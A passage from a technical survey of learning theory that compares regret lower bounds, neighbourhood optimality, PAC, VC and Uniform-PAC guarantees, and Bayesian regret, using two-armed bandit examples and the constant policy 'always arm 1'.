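The regret of sensible policies can also stay below the bound for a long time. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with its probability of being the best given the data so far. They used six arms with reward probabilities between 0.005 and 0.05 and averaged the regret over 500 runs. The regret stayed far below the supposed lower bound unless the number of rounds was extremely large.

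They also prove bounds for short runs. These bounds require only that the policy give each best arm at least an equal share of the plays in every environment. "Always arm 1" fails this condition in B. If the arms give rewards with probabilities 0.5 and 0.49, and the set of environments includes every other pair of probabilities, a policy that meets the condition must give the worse arm at least a quarter of the first 625 plays. For A, where the gap between the arms is much larger, the same result covers only the first round.

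*Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui, 2011) studies a weaker eligibility rule. A policy is α-consistent if its regret grows more slowly than n^a for every a above α, so ordinary consistency is the case α = 0. For α-consistent policies, the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − α. With α = 0.8, the bound in A falls from 112 plays to about 22.

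A more serious consequence is that there may no longer be a best policy. Burnetas and Katehakis found consistent policies that achieve the lower bound in every environment, which justifies using the bound as a benchmark. Salomon and colleagues prove that no policy is best in every environment once α exceeds 0.2. Their proof uses versions of UCB that explore less than usual. These have very low regret when each arm always gives the same reward, but regret close to n^(1−2ρ) in some noisier environments, where ρ < ½ sets the amount of exploration. No single policy can match both the versions that explore more and those that explore less in every environment.

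If a policy's average regret per round only has to tend to zero, the logarithmic bound no longer holds. A policy can then have regret of order ln ln n in every two-armed bandit with fixed rewards. But however weak the eligibility rule, every policy still has regret of at least logarithmic order in some environment.

### Which neighbours should count?

More recent standards don't always rely on a limit or a single type of neighbourhood. For example, the standard of Dick and colleagues compares a dataset only with its own large subsets.

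Dang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality in Mean Estimation*, propose neighbourhood optimality for estimating the mean of an unknown distribution from n observations. They assign each distribution p a set of neighbours N(p) and an error level ε(p). The error levels form a neighbourhood Pareto bound if, for every p, no estimator can do both of the following with probability 1 − δ:

- have an error of at most ε(q) on every neighbour q of p
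- have an error strictly below ε(p) on p itself

An estimator is neighbourhood optimal if its error is within a constant factor of such a bound. The definition may also allow the estimator a constant factor more data. If no distribution has neighbours, the estimator must match the best estimator for each p, which no estimator can do. If every distribution is a neighbour of every other, the definition reduces to admissibility, which constant estimators satisfy. For an intermediate choice of neighbours, Dang and colleagues prove that the median-of-means estimator is neighbourhood optimal and that constant estimators are not. The median-of-means estimator divides the data into groups, averages each group and returns the median of the averages.

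For every distribution with a finite mean, they also construct a partner distribution with a substantially different mean, such that n observations aren't enough to reliably tell the two apart. The partner's density is never more than twice the original's, so extreme values are at most twice as likely. As a result, no reasonable estimator can achieve an error of smaller order than σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) in the long run, where σ is the distribution's standard deviation. An estimator can benefit from a small σ without being given its value, but further improvement requires additional information, such as that the distribution is symmetric.

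Dang and colleagues argue that local minimax bounds are too sensitive to the choice of neighbours. Suppose that q is a normal distribution and that its only neighbour, q′, is a copy of q with a tiny probability of an enormous value, which raises its mean by a million. Samples would rarely reveal the difference between q and q′, so no estimator of the mean can have an error below half a million on both. Half a million is therefore a valid local minimax bound at q, even though ordinary estimators have an error well below 1 on q.

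Under neighbourhood optimality, a lucky estimator rules out this bound. The constant estimator that returns the mean of p has no error on p and a tiny error on q, far below the half million allowed. It beats the proposed error level at p and meets it at q, p's only neighbour. The example is a good argument for the new definition when nobody knows which neighbours are sensible. It is less of a problem for the classical theorem, where the neighbourhoods contain only values within a few standard errors. Under both definitions, someone has to decide which other cases an estimator should handle well.

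### Learning from a fixed batch of data

In some problems, even after the lucky algorithms have been removed, no single algorithm has regret within a constant factor of the best remaining algorithm's in every environment. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* for an agent that must choose an arm using only existing records, such as a hospital's past treatments, without running new tests. Regret here is the expected difference between the mean reward of the best arm and that of the chosen arm.

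Some rules adjust each arm's average by a margin, which is larger for arms with less data, and choose the arm with the highest result. An optimistic rule adds the margin, a pessimistic rule subtracts it, and a greedy rule uses the average alone. All three are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so comparing their worst cases doesn't show which is better. But their results differ greatly in individual environments. If the records cover one good arm well and the other arms poorly, the pessimistic rule tends to choose the good arm, while the optimistic rule may choose a bad arm with little data. If the records cover only the bad arms well, the optimistic rule does better.

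Xiao and colleagues use Lai and Robbins's approach to look for a standard for each environment. They first exclude every algorithm whose worst-case regret is more than a constant factor above the minimax. When there is enough data, this rules out algorithms that always make the same choice. They then compare an algorithm with the best remaining one in each environment. If the constant factor is large enough, every algorithm has regret many times that of the best remaining one in some environment, and the ratio grows without limit as the data grow.

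The proof uses two environments with the arms' means swapped. Suppose arms 1 and 2 have means 1 and 0 in the first environment, and 0 and 1 in the second, with 100 observations of each arm and normal noise of variance 1. A rule that chooses arm 1 unless its observed average is more than 0.1 below arm 2's does better in the first environment and worse in the second. A rule with the opposite bias does the reverse. Both rules have acceptable worst-case regret, so both count as competitors, but no algorithm can match the first rule in the first environment and the second rule in the second.

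An online agent can reduce its chance of a mistake by running a few more tests. An algorithm that already makes the best possible use of fixed data can reduce one kind of mistake only by making the other more likely.

The result concerns ratios, though, and the differences in reward can be negligible. In the example, the rule that picks the higher average has a regret of less than one trillionth in both environments. The favourably biased rule's regret is about 200 times smaller, which improves the reward by less than one trillionth. The theorem therefore rules out a standard based on constant factors, but it does not show that the unbiased rule is a bad choice.

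Xiao and colleagues propose weighting each environment by how hard it is to predict the value of its best arm. The pessimistic rule is optimal by this criterion. If every arm's true mean lies within its margin, the rule's regret is at most twice the best arm's margin, so it does well whenever the records cover the best arm well.

Wolfowitz might have objected that the weights were chosen to suit the winner, since the criterion was introduced partly to justify pessimistic methods that were already popular. But there is also a practical argument for pessimism. If five of ten arms, chosen at random, have plentiful data, the pessimistic rule has a lower regret bound than the optimistic one with probability at least 99.6 per cent. With two arms, one of them well covered, the guaranteed probability falls to 50 per cent, and in simulations each rule was better in half of the environments.

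## What is uniform in a PAC or Uniform-PAC bound?

The user of a PAC bound chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The theorem then gives a number of examples, or of mistakes, that depends only on ε, δ and the size of the problem, so the bound is uniform over environments. Many PAC theorems are also uniform over candidates, accuracy levels or time, and each kind of uniformity solves a different problem.

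### One sample size for every source of data

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced this kind of guarantee for programs that learn a yes-or-no concept from examples. A class of concepts is learnable if one algorithm works for every concept in the class and every probability distribution over its positive examples. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm must produce a program that has no false positives and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive examples. The user chooses h, and the running time may grow only polynomially with h, the number of variables and the size of the concept.

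Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, the types not yet seen make up less than 1/h of the urn, with probability above 1 − 1/h. For 10 types and h = 100, about 2,900 draws are enough, whatever the proportions. This is possible only because the number of types has a known limit. If every marble were a different type, a small sample would show little about the rest.

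Modern definitions use separate numbers for the error and the failure probability. A learner PAC-learns a class of classifiers if there is a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution of the data, m(ε, δ) examples bring its error rate within ε of the best classifier's error rate in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorists call this version agnostic because it doesn't assume that any classifier in the class is perfect. The same function must work for every distribution, whereas a universal rate lets its constants depend on the distribution.

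For a finite class H, Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, gives the sample size

m(ε, δ) = (2/ε²) ln((|H| + 1)/δ)

where |H| is the number of classifiers. The learner simply picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the examples. With 1,000 classifiers and ε = δ = 0.05, about 7,900 examples are enough.

This formula is no use for an infinite class, such as all thresholds on a line. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension replaces the number of classifiers with the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds that output 1 above a cutoff have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0. Intervals have VC dimension 2. For a class of VC dimension d, it is enough that

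√(2/m) · (√(d(ln m + 1 − ln d)) + √(ln(2/δ))) ≤ ε

With d = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, this requires about 22,000 examples. The bound is loose for such a simple class, but it covers infinitely many thresholds and every data distribution.

### Why the class must be restricted

No learner can do this for the class of all classifiers on an infinite set of inputs. Sutherland proves the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if the number of examples m is at most half the VC dimension, then for every learner there is a distribution on which its error rate exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some classifier in the class makes no errors on it.

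1. Pick 2m inputs that the class can label in every way, and make them equally likely.
2. Toss a fair coin for each label. Whatever the result, some classifier in the class fits all the labels.
3. The learner sees at most m of the 2m inputs, so a new input is one it hasn't seen with probability at least one half. The label of such an input is a coin toss that the data do not help to predict. The average error rate is therefore at least 1/4.
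4. Since this is an average over all labellings, at least one labelling gives an expected error rate of 1/4 or more. An error rate can't exceed 1, so for this labelling it must be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The hard labelling depends on the learner and on m, so the theorem doesn't imply that any single source of data makes a learner fail forever. In the earlier example of the occupied rooms, the class has infinite VC dimension and so is not PAC learnable, yet one learner succeeds exponentially fast on each fixed distribution.

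When the number of examples m is more than half the VC dimension d, some distribution still gives an error rate above (d − 1)/(32m) with probability greater than 1 per cent. Together with the upper bound, these results show that a class of yes-or-no classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Wolpert proved a related theorem that all learners have the same error on unseen inputs if we average over all possible ways of labelling them. Sutherland argues that learning from data is still justified, contrary to what some people conclude from the theorem, because the world is not uniformly random and some classes work better than others in our experience. This is a good reason to restrict the class, but it doesn't determine which restriction to choose.

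The VC dimension measures how varied a class is, and a class with little variety may still contain nothing useful. For example, if we reverse the answers of all thresholds on the same arbitrary set of inputs, the new class looks much stranger than the old one, but it has the same VC dimension and needs no more data.

For example, the class that contains only the classifier "never spam" has VC dimension 0. A learner that always returns "never spam" PAC-learns this class without any examples, because its output is compared only with itself. The guarantee holds for every possible distribution of mail, yet a constant classifier meets it because the comparison class is too small. A PAC bound therefore needs both a stated set of distributions and a benchmark worth matching.

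### Choosing among many candidates

Suppose a test has 20 yes-or-no questions whose right answers are decided by coin tosses, and someone writes out every possible answer sheet. Exactly one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) sheets has all the right answers. Each sheet is fixed in advance and ignores the questions, as a constant policy ignores its observations. Any sheet chosen before marking is very unlikely to get a perfect score, but someone who marks them all and keeps the best is certain to find one that does. The writer of that sheet would still get about half of any further questions wrong.

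Training a machine learning system involves the same kind of selection, so a guarantee for the selected candidate must hold for all the candidates at once.

Suppose that there are N candidates and m independent tests, all drawn from the same distribution.

1. A candidate with a failure rate above ε passes one test with probability below 1 − ε. It passes all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
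2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. So the chance that any candidate with a failure rate above ε passes every test is at most N·e^(−εm).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes all m tests has a failure rate of at most this ε. Learning theorists call this an Occam bound, after Occam's razor, because it is tighter for smaller sets of candidates. For δ = 0.05, the bound gives these figures.

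| Number of candidates | Bound on the failure rate after 300 tests without failure | Tests without failure needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 991 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6% | 1,682 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 10.2% | 3,063 |

The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates need fewer than six times as many tests as one. But for the 2²⁰ answer sheets and 20 tests, the bound is 84 per cent, so the perfect score is almost no evidence.

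If the best candidate fails some tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker bound. The true failure rate is at most √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2m)) above the observed one. After 300 tests, this margin is about 7 percentage points with one candidate and 17 with a million.

N has to count every candidate the procedure could have selected, including those nobody built. Suppose an engineer runs a program on a fixed set of 300 tests, learns the number of the first test it fails, and repairs the program by a fixed procedure. There are 300 possible second versions, one for each test that could fail first, and 90,000 possible third versions. If the third version passes every test, N is 90,301 and the bound is 4.8 per cent, although the engineer wrote only three programs.

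Counting candidates is impractical for a large neural network. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so certifying a failure rate of 1 per cent this way takes more than a billion tests without failure. Far fewer tests are needed if the network is chosen first and 300 new tests are drawn afterwards. The network is then a single candidate fixed in advance, and if it passes them all, the bound is 1 per cent. If it fails and the engineer repairs it and reuses the same tests, the bound must count multiple candidates again, because the repaired network was not fixed before the tests were drawn.

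### Unequal weights

The derivation gives each candidate an equal share, δ/N, of the permitted failure probability. A designer who expects some candidates to be better can divide it unequally. Give candidate i a weight wᵢ, with weights that sum to at most one, and let its share be δwᵢ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes all m tests has a failure rate of at most

(ln(1/wᵢ) + ln(1/δ))/m

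Equal weights of 1/N give the earlier bound. Suppose instead that one candidate has weight one half and a million others share the other half equally. After 300 tests without failure, the bound is 1.2 per cent for the favoured candidate and 5.8 per cent for each of the others. Because every test is run on every candidate, favouring one raises the bound for the rest by only about 0.2 percentage points, whereas favouring one arm of a bandit raises the bounds for the other arms far more.

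The designer must choose the weights before seeing the results. If the weights are a poor guess, the bound is still valid but is loose for the candidate that does well. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the same idea to randomised candidates.

A common choice is to give each candidate the weight 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its description, using a code in which no description is the beginning of another. An answer sheet for m tests takes m bits, so the bound on its error rate is above ln 2, or 69 per cent, however many tests it passes. A short rule such as "always yes" can get a good bound after passing 300 randomly drawn tests. This is correct, because such a rule probably does suit the distribution the tests came from. If all the tests come from environment A, "always arm 1" can pass them, and the bound then covers its performance in A but not in environment B.

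### Counting an agent's mistakes

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from rewards, and its standard model is the Markov decision process. The environment has S states and the agent has A actions. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state, the action and sometimes the step. Each episode lasts H steps and then the environment resets, so a mistake's effect on the environment ends with the episode.

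A PAC bound also needs a restricted class of environments or policies. For example, suppose an agent sets 20 two-way switches on a lock in order, and only one of the 2²⁰ sequences earns a reward. If each partial sequence is a separate state, nothing the agent sees before the end shows whether it is on the right path, and it needs about half a million episodes on average to find the reward. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a general version of this result. For some sets of policies, any learner needs on the order of min{A^H, |Π|, SA}/ε² samples, where |Π| is the number of policies in the set, even with a simulator it can start from any state. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that efficient PAC learning is impossible without restrictions on the environment or the policies.

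Jia and colleagues look for the equivalent of the VC dimension and propose the spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state–action pairs that the policies in a set can reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. If each policy takes action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else, the capacity with 20 steps is only 21. A small capacity is necessary and sufficient for efficient learning with a simulator, but it is not sufficient without one, because some sets with a small capacity then need more than polynomially many episodes.

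Dann and colleagues restrict the numbers of states, actions and steps instead. Let Δₖ be the gap in episode k, meaning the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent uses in that episode. Let N_ε be the number of episodes in an endless run with a gap above ε. They compare three kinds of guarantee:

- A PAC bound states that N_ε ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, for an ε fixed in advance.
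- A regret bound limits the sum of the gaps over the first T episodes, either in expectation or with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A Uniform-PAC bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, N_ε ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, ln(1/δ)) for every ε > 0 at once.

The function F must be polynomial in its arguments. Three simple patterns of gaps show that the three guarantees allow different behaviour. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) uses the pattern in the second row as an example.

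| Gap in episode k | Regret after 10,000 episodes | Episodes with a gap above 0.1 | Episodes with a gap above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in every episode | 500 | none | infinitely many |
| 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, otherwise 0 | 100 | infinitely many | infinitely many |
| 1/√k | about 199 | 99 | 9,999 |

An agent with the first pattern meets any PAC bound for ε = 0.1 but never improves. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms behave like this, because they stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best. An agent with the second pattern has low regret but keeps making the worst possible mistake, so in a hospital it would go on giving some patients the worst treatment forever. Only the third pattern satisfies a Uniform-PAC bound, with N_ε ≤ 1/ε².

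### Can an agent have both low regret and few mistakes?

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both expected regret that grows more slowly than T and a finite PAC bound for small ε in all two-armed bandits. Their argument uses two environments, A and B.

1. Suppose a policy has a PAC bound of F for ε = 0.1 in A. Each play of arm 2 there has a gap of 0.2, so with probability at least 1 − δ the policy plays arm 2 at most F times in an endless run.
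2. A and B differ only in arm 2. Each play of that arm makes the observed history at most 7/3 times less likely in B than in A.
3. In B, the policy therefore plays arm 2 at most F times with probability at least (1 − δ)(3/7)^F, which is greater than zero.
4. When this happens, it loses 0.2 coins in all but F rounds, so its expected regret in B grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The growth can be extremely slow. With F = 20 and δ = 0.05, the argument guarantees an expected loss of only about 8 coins over a billion rounds. The 101-round trial and the consistent policy fall on opposite sides of this divide.

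The theorem's proof also tacitly assumes that the policy is deterministic, as Sukenik and Merlis (2026) point out in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*. A randomised policy's gap in a round is an average over its possible actions, so it can be tiny even though the policy still occasionally plays the worse arm.

For example, suppose a policy tests arm 2 with probability 1/√t in round t. Otherwise, it plays arm 2 if that arm has won more than half of its plays, and arm 1 if not. In A, testing adds a gap of at most 0.2/√t, which falls below 0.01 after round 400. Wrong choices between tests become rare quickly enough that the total number of coins lost to them is bounded. The policy therefore has regret of order √n and a finite expected number of mistakes at each accuracy level. If we counted each play of the worse arm as a mistake, the original theorem would apply again.

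High-probability regret is easier to combine with a PAC bound, but converting one into the other loses much of the guarantee. A PAC algorithm for accuracy ε may incur the maximum loss in about 1/ε² episodes and a loss of ε in each of the rest. Its regret over T episodes can therefore be about 1/ε² + εT, which the best choice of ε reduces to order T^(2/3). Over a million episodes that is 10,000, ignoring constants, whereas the best regret bounds grow as √T, which is 1,000. In the other direction, a regret bound implies no PAC bound for the same algorithm, as the second pattern in the table shows.

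A Uniform-PAC bound converts to a regret bound without worsening the rate. Suppose that, for every ε, at most C/ε² episodes have a gap above ε. Then the jth largest gap is at most √(C/j), and the T largest gaps sum to at most 2√(CT). So, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret over T episodes is of order √T, and the gap tends to zero. The algorithm also has a PAC bound for every ε without taking ε as an input.

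### How UBEV achieves a Uniform-PAC bound

Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV ("upper bounding the expected next state value"), acts on optimistic estimates, as UCB does in bandits. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step. For each action in each state, it adds the average reward so far to the average estimated value of the states that followed, together with a margin for uncertainty. It then plans to take the action with the highest total. The margin is a multiple of

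φ = √((2 ln ln max{e, n} + ln(18SAH/δ))/n)

where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state and step. With 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.37 after 100 tries, 0.039 after 10,000 and 0.004 after a million.

Earlier algorithms with good regret bounds used margins of order √(ln(T)/n), where T is the number of episodes so far. If the agent stops taking an action, n stays the same but T keeps growing, so the margin eventually becomes large enough for the agent to try the action again. The agent therefore tries every action infinitely many times, including bad ones. UBEV's margin depends only on n, so it doesn't grow when the agent stops taking an action.

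This margin has to be valid for every n, however large. One way to ensure this is to use the weighted bound from the previous discussion, with sample sizes in place of candidates. The bound assigns a share of δ proportional to 1/n² to the possibility that the estimate after n tries is wrong, and these shares have a finite sum. The margins then shrink as √(ln(n)/n). Dann and colleagues use the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays over an endless run and allows the faster rate √(ln ln(n)/n).

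They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ε at once, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) · min{1 + εS²A, S}

up to logarithmic factors. Each sense in which this theorem is uniform has its own source.

| Uniform over | Source of the uniformity |
|---|---|
| Environments | The bound depends on the environment only through S, A and H |
| States, actions and steps | The term ln(SAH) in the margin, which plays the part of ln N in the Occam bound |
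| Time | Margins that are valid for every n |
| Accuracy levels | An algorithm that never stops learning and doesn't use ε |

The name "Uniform-PAC" refers to uniformity over accuracy levels, which is the new part of the guarantee. Like the other guarantees, Uniform-PAC doesn't exclude the policy "always arm 1" if the class contains only A.

Even if the class also includes B, the bound allows the agent to fail with probability δ. With δ = 0.05, an agent could play "always arm 1" in one run out of 20 if it met the bound in the others.

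### Fewer mistakes and larger problems

UBEV's bound is large even for small problems. With 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, it is about 19 million episodes before constants and logarithms. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lowers the order to SAH³/ε², or 375,000 episodes in this example. For a finite table of states, this matches the known worst-case lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The result covers high-probability regret and the number of episodes needed to find one policy within ε of the best, but it does not cover all accuracy levels at once.

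A limit on the number of mistakes does not show when they happen. In *Policy Certificates* (2018), Dann, Li and colleagues propose that an algorithm publish a bound on its gap, called a certificate, before each episode. A doctor could then intervene when the certificate for the next patient is too large. The definition also limits how many certificates may exceed any given ε, so the algorithm can't satisfy it by always publishing the largest possible gap. Because each certificate bounds the gap, this limit also implies a Uniform-PAC bound.

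*Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a Uniform-PAC algorithm may still use a very bad policy in some late round. The paper instead requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every round t stay below a bound that shrinks as t grows. No such bound can shrink faster than 1/√t in every bandit. Algorithms that permanently drop arms once the evidence is strong enough achieve nearly this rate. Optimistic algorithms can't, because they may return to a poor arm late in the run. Since one of these optimistic algorithms is nearly optimal by the Uniform-PAC standard, the new guarantee is strictly stronger. It is also more suitable for clinical trials, where each patient's treatment matters.

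Other work gives bounds that don't depend on the number of states, which is far too large in most applications. He et al. assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, and obtain a Uniform-PAC bound of order d³H⁵/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary methods fail here because their margins grow with the amount of past data, so the algorithm divides its data into separate levels of precision. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) extends the approach to a broader family of models. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, assume only that the value of every policy is linear in the features. Their algorithm runs efficiently without a simulator, but it requires deterministic transitions.

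All these bounds are uniform over environments that satisfy the stated assumption, but a user may have no way to check that assumption. Steier lists as an open problem finding Uniform-PAC bounds for kernel methods and over-parameterised models under conditions that users can verify from data. Some applications also impose limits on safety or cost. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives the first Uniform-PAC algorithm for such problems. In the paper's experiment, the algorithm converged to the best permitted policy, while the older methods oscillated and broke the constraints.

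Each of these guarantees still allows an agent to fail forever with probability δ. Sukenik and Merlis remove this possibility by bounding the expected number of rounds with a gap above ε. If that expected number is finite for every ε, the gap tends to zero with probability 1. No deterministic policy can achieve this in all two-armed bandits, but Thompson sampling does. Its expected number of such rounds is of order K³/ε² in every K-armed bandit with rewards between 0 and 1.

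In easy environments, a policy that has to work for every ε makes far more small mistakes than one designed for a single accuracy level. For fixed gaps between the arms, an algorithm given ε in advance can keep the expected number of mistakes to order ln(1/ε), while a consistent policy that has to work for every ε makes at least order 1/ε mistakes in expectation. In A, the lower bound is about 1.9/ε for arbitrarily small values of ε.

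## Does averaging over a prior exclude lucky policies?

A designer can weight environments, just as one can weight candidate programs in an Occam bound. The Bayesian regret of a policy π, written BRₙ(π, w), is its regret averaged over environments ν with prior weights w(ν).

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest reward averaged over the prior. It also has the lowest Bayesian regret, because the best possible reward in each environment doesn't depend on the policy. It acts as if the class were a single environment whose probabilities are weighted averages of the individual environments' probabilities, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation.

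For the pair A and B, averaging excludes the constant policies in the long run if both environments have positive weight. But in a run of fixed length, a constant policy can be Bayes-optimal.

### From the average to each environment

Regret is never negative, so the weighted regret in a single environment ν, w(ν)Rₙ(π, ν), can't exceed the average. Dividing by the weight w(ν) gives a bound on the regret in that environment:

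Rₙ(π, ν) ≤ BRₙ(π, w)/w(ν)

This bound leads to a theorem for countable classes, whose environments can be listed as a first, a second and so on. Suppose that all the weights are positive and that regret is measured on a scale where it is at most 1, such as regret per round with rewards between 0 and 1. Then the Bayesian regret of a family of policies tends to zero as the horizon grows if and only if the family's regret tends to zero in every environment.

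1. If the Bayesian regret tends to zero, so does the Bayesian regret divided by w(ν), because w(ν) is a fixed positive number. The regret in ν is no larger than this.
2. Conversely, suppose that the regret tends to zero in every environment, and choose any ε > 0. Because the weights sum to one, some finite set of environments has a total weight of at least 1 − ε/2. The remaining environments add at most ε/2 to the average, since regret is at most 1.
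3. Beyond some horizon, the regret in every environment of the finite set is below ε/2. The Bayesian regret is then below ε.

It follows that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable countable class. By the theorem, the Bayesian regret of any family that learns the class tends to zero. The Bayes-optimal family's Bayesian regret is no higher, so it also tends to zero, and therefore the family's regret tends to zero in every environment. The designer doesn't need to know which family learns the class, and any positive weights work.

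In the limit, requiring Bayesian regret per round to vanish is the same as requiring a per-environment guarantee. This requirement excludes "always arm 1", whose Bayesian regret per round stays at 0.2 times the prior weight of B, and it allows the same delayed learners.

The theorem requires a countable class. If arm 2 could pay with any probability between 0 and 1, a smooth prior would give each probability zero weight, and the bound would not limit the regret in any single environment.

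### Small averages at a fixed horizon

The bound is often useless at a fixed horizon. Suppose regret is at most 1 and a policy has a Bayesian regret of 0.01. In an environment with prior weight 0.001, the bound on the policy's regret is 0.01/0.001 = 10, which is ten times the largest possible regret.

The bound is below 1 only for environments whose prior weight exceeds the Bayesian regret. Since the weights sum to one, a Bayesian regret of 0.01 gives a bound below 1 for fewer than 100 environments, however many the class contains. With infinitely many environments, the weights must shrink towards zero. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, bounding the regret in the twentieth environment by 0.1 requires a Bayesian regret of about one ten-millionth.

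### When is "always arm 1" the best policy?

Let B have weight p and A have weight 1 − p, again with 10,000 rounds. "Always arm 1" has regret 0 in A and 2,000 in B, so its Bayesian regret is 2,000p. The policy that plays each arm 300 times and keeps the better one has regret of about 60 in both environments, so the constant policy has lower Bayesian regret when p is below about 0.03. The constant policy also has lower Bayesian regret than the 101-round trial of arm 2 when p is below about 0.01.

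Shorter trials do better when p is small, but for very small p no trial is worthwhile. Playing arm 1 provides no evidence about whether the environment is A or B, so any policy behaves identically in both until it first plays arm 2. Let q be the probability that it ever plays arm 2. Compared with "always arm 1", the policy loses at least 0.2q coins in A and gains at most 2,000q in B. If p is below 1/10,001, the weighted loss is larger than the weighted gain, so "always arm 1" is exactly Bayes-optimal.

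The real threshold is somewhat higher, because a policy that tries arm 2 can't be sure of recognising B. Once arm 1 is the best choice, it remains so, because playing it teaches the agent nothing and leaves fewer rounds in which to benefit from a discovery. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore starts with arm 2, if it plays that arm at all, and switches to arm 1 when the odds for B fall too low. These odds depend only on the difference between wins and losses, so except near the end of the run, the policy switches once losses exceed wins by a fixed number.

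The shortest such trial stops as soon as losses outnumber wins. In A this takes 2.5 plays and loses 0.5 coins on average. In B the trial ends by mistake with probability 3/7, and otherwise the agent stays with arm 2, so on average it gains about 1,143 coins over "always arm 1". The trial is worthwhile when p is above about 1 in 2,300. The table shows the Bayes-optimal policy for several values of p.

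| Weight of B | Switch to arm 1 when losses exceed wins by | Regret in A | Regret in B | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 2.0 | 67 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 | 857 | 1.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0 (never play arm 2) | 0 | 2,000 | 0.2 |

The Bayesian regret is low in every row, but the regret in B ranges from almost nothing to the maximum. In the last row, the weight bound is 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000, which equals the regret in B.

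Whether the last row is a failure depends on where p comes from. Suppose a company tests new adverts against its current one and knows from long experience that only one in 100,000 is better. Showing each of 100,000 new adverts once would lose about 20,000 coins, while the good one could gain at most 2,000. The company is right to ignore the new adverts, and it has evidence for that decision even though its policy never uses any evidence.

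The same calculation is much less reassuring if p is only a guess. A designer who wrongly thinks B is almost impossible gets an agent that loses 2,000 coins in B and never sees a sign of the mistake. "Always arm 1" is optimal on average under the designer's prior, but it gives no guarantee for B, and low Bayesian regret is no substitute for a user who needs one.

The threshold falls to about 4.4/n for a run of n rounds. With p = 0.0001, the constant policy stops being Bayes-optimal at about 44,000 rounds, as the theorem about learnable classes requires. But this happens only if the agent looks further ahead in longer runs. If the discount is fixed at γ = 0.99, all future rounds have a total weight of 100, and the same argument shows that an agent with p below 1/101 never plays arm 2, even in an endless run.

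### The least favourable prior

A designer who doesn't trust any value of p can prepare for the hardest one. Imagine a game in which an opponent chooses the prior to make the Bayesian regret large, and the agent chooses a policy to make it small. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that, with finitely many environments, actions, observations and rounds, it doesn't matter who moves first:

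max over w of min over π of BRₙ(π, w) = min over π of max over ν ∈ E of Rₙ(π, ν)

The right-hand side is the minimax regret of the class. A prior that achieves the maximum on the left is called least favourable. The policies must be able to randomise, because otherwise the right-hand side can be larger.

One half of this equation follows without a theorem because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. For any prior, the lowest achievable Bayesian regret is therefore a lower bound on the minimax regret. Sutherland's no-free-lunch proof uses the same idea, with a prior that sets the labels by coin tosses.

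The least favourable prior for A and B puts a weight of about 0.14 on B. Under that prior, stopping at a difference of 7 and stopping at 8 are equally good, each with a Bayesian regret of about 3.8 coins. Neither is minimax optimal, since the first loses 5.3 coins in B and the second loses 4.0 in A. If the agent tosses a coin before the run to choose between them, its regret is about 3.8 coins in both environments. The minimax regret for A and B is therefore about 3.8 coins, whereas the earlier bounds only placed it between 2.6 and 21.

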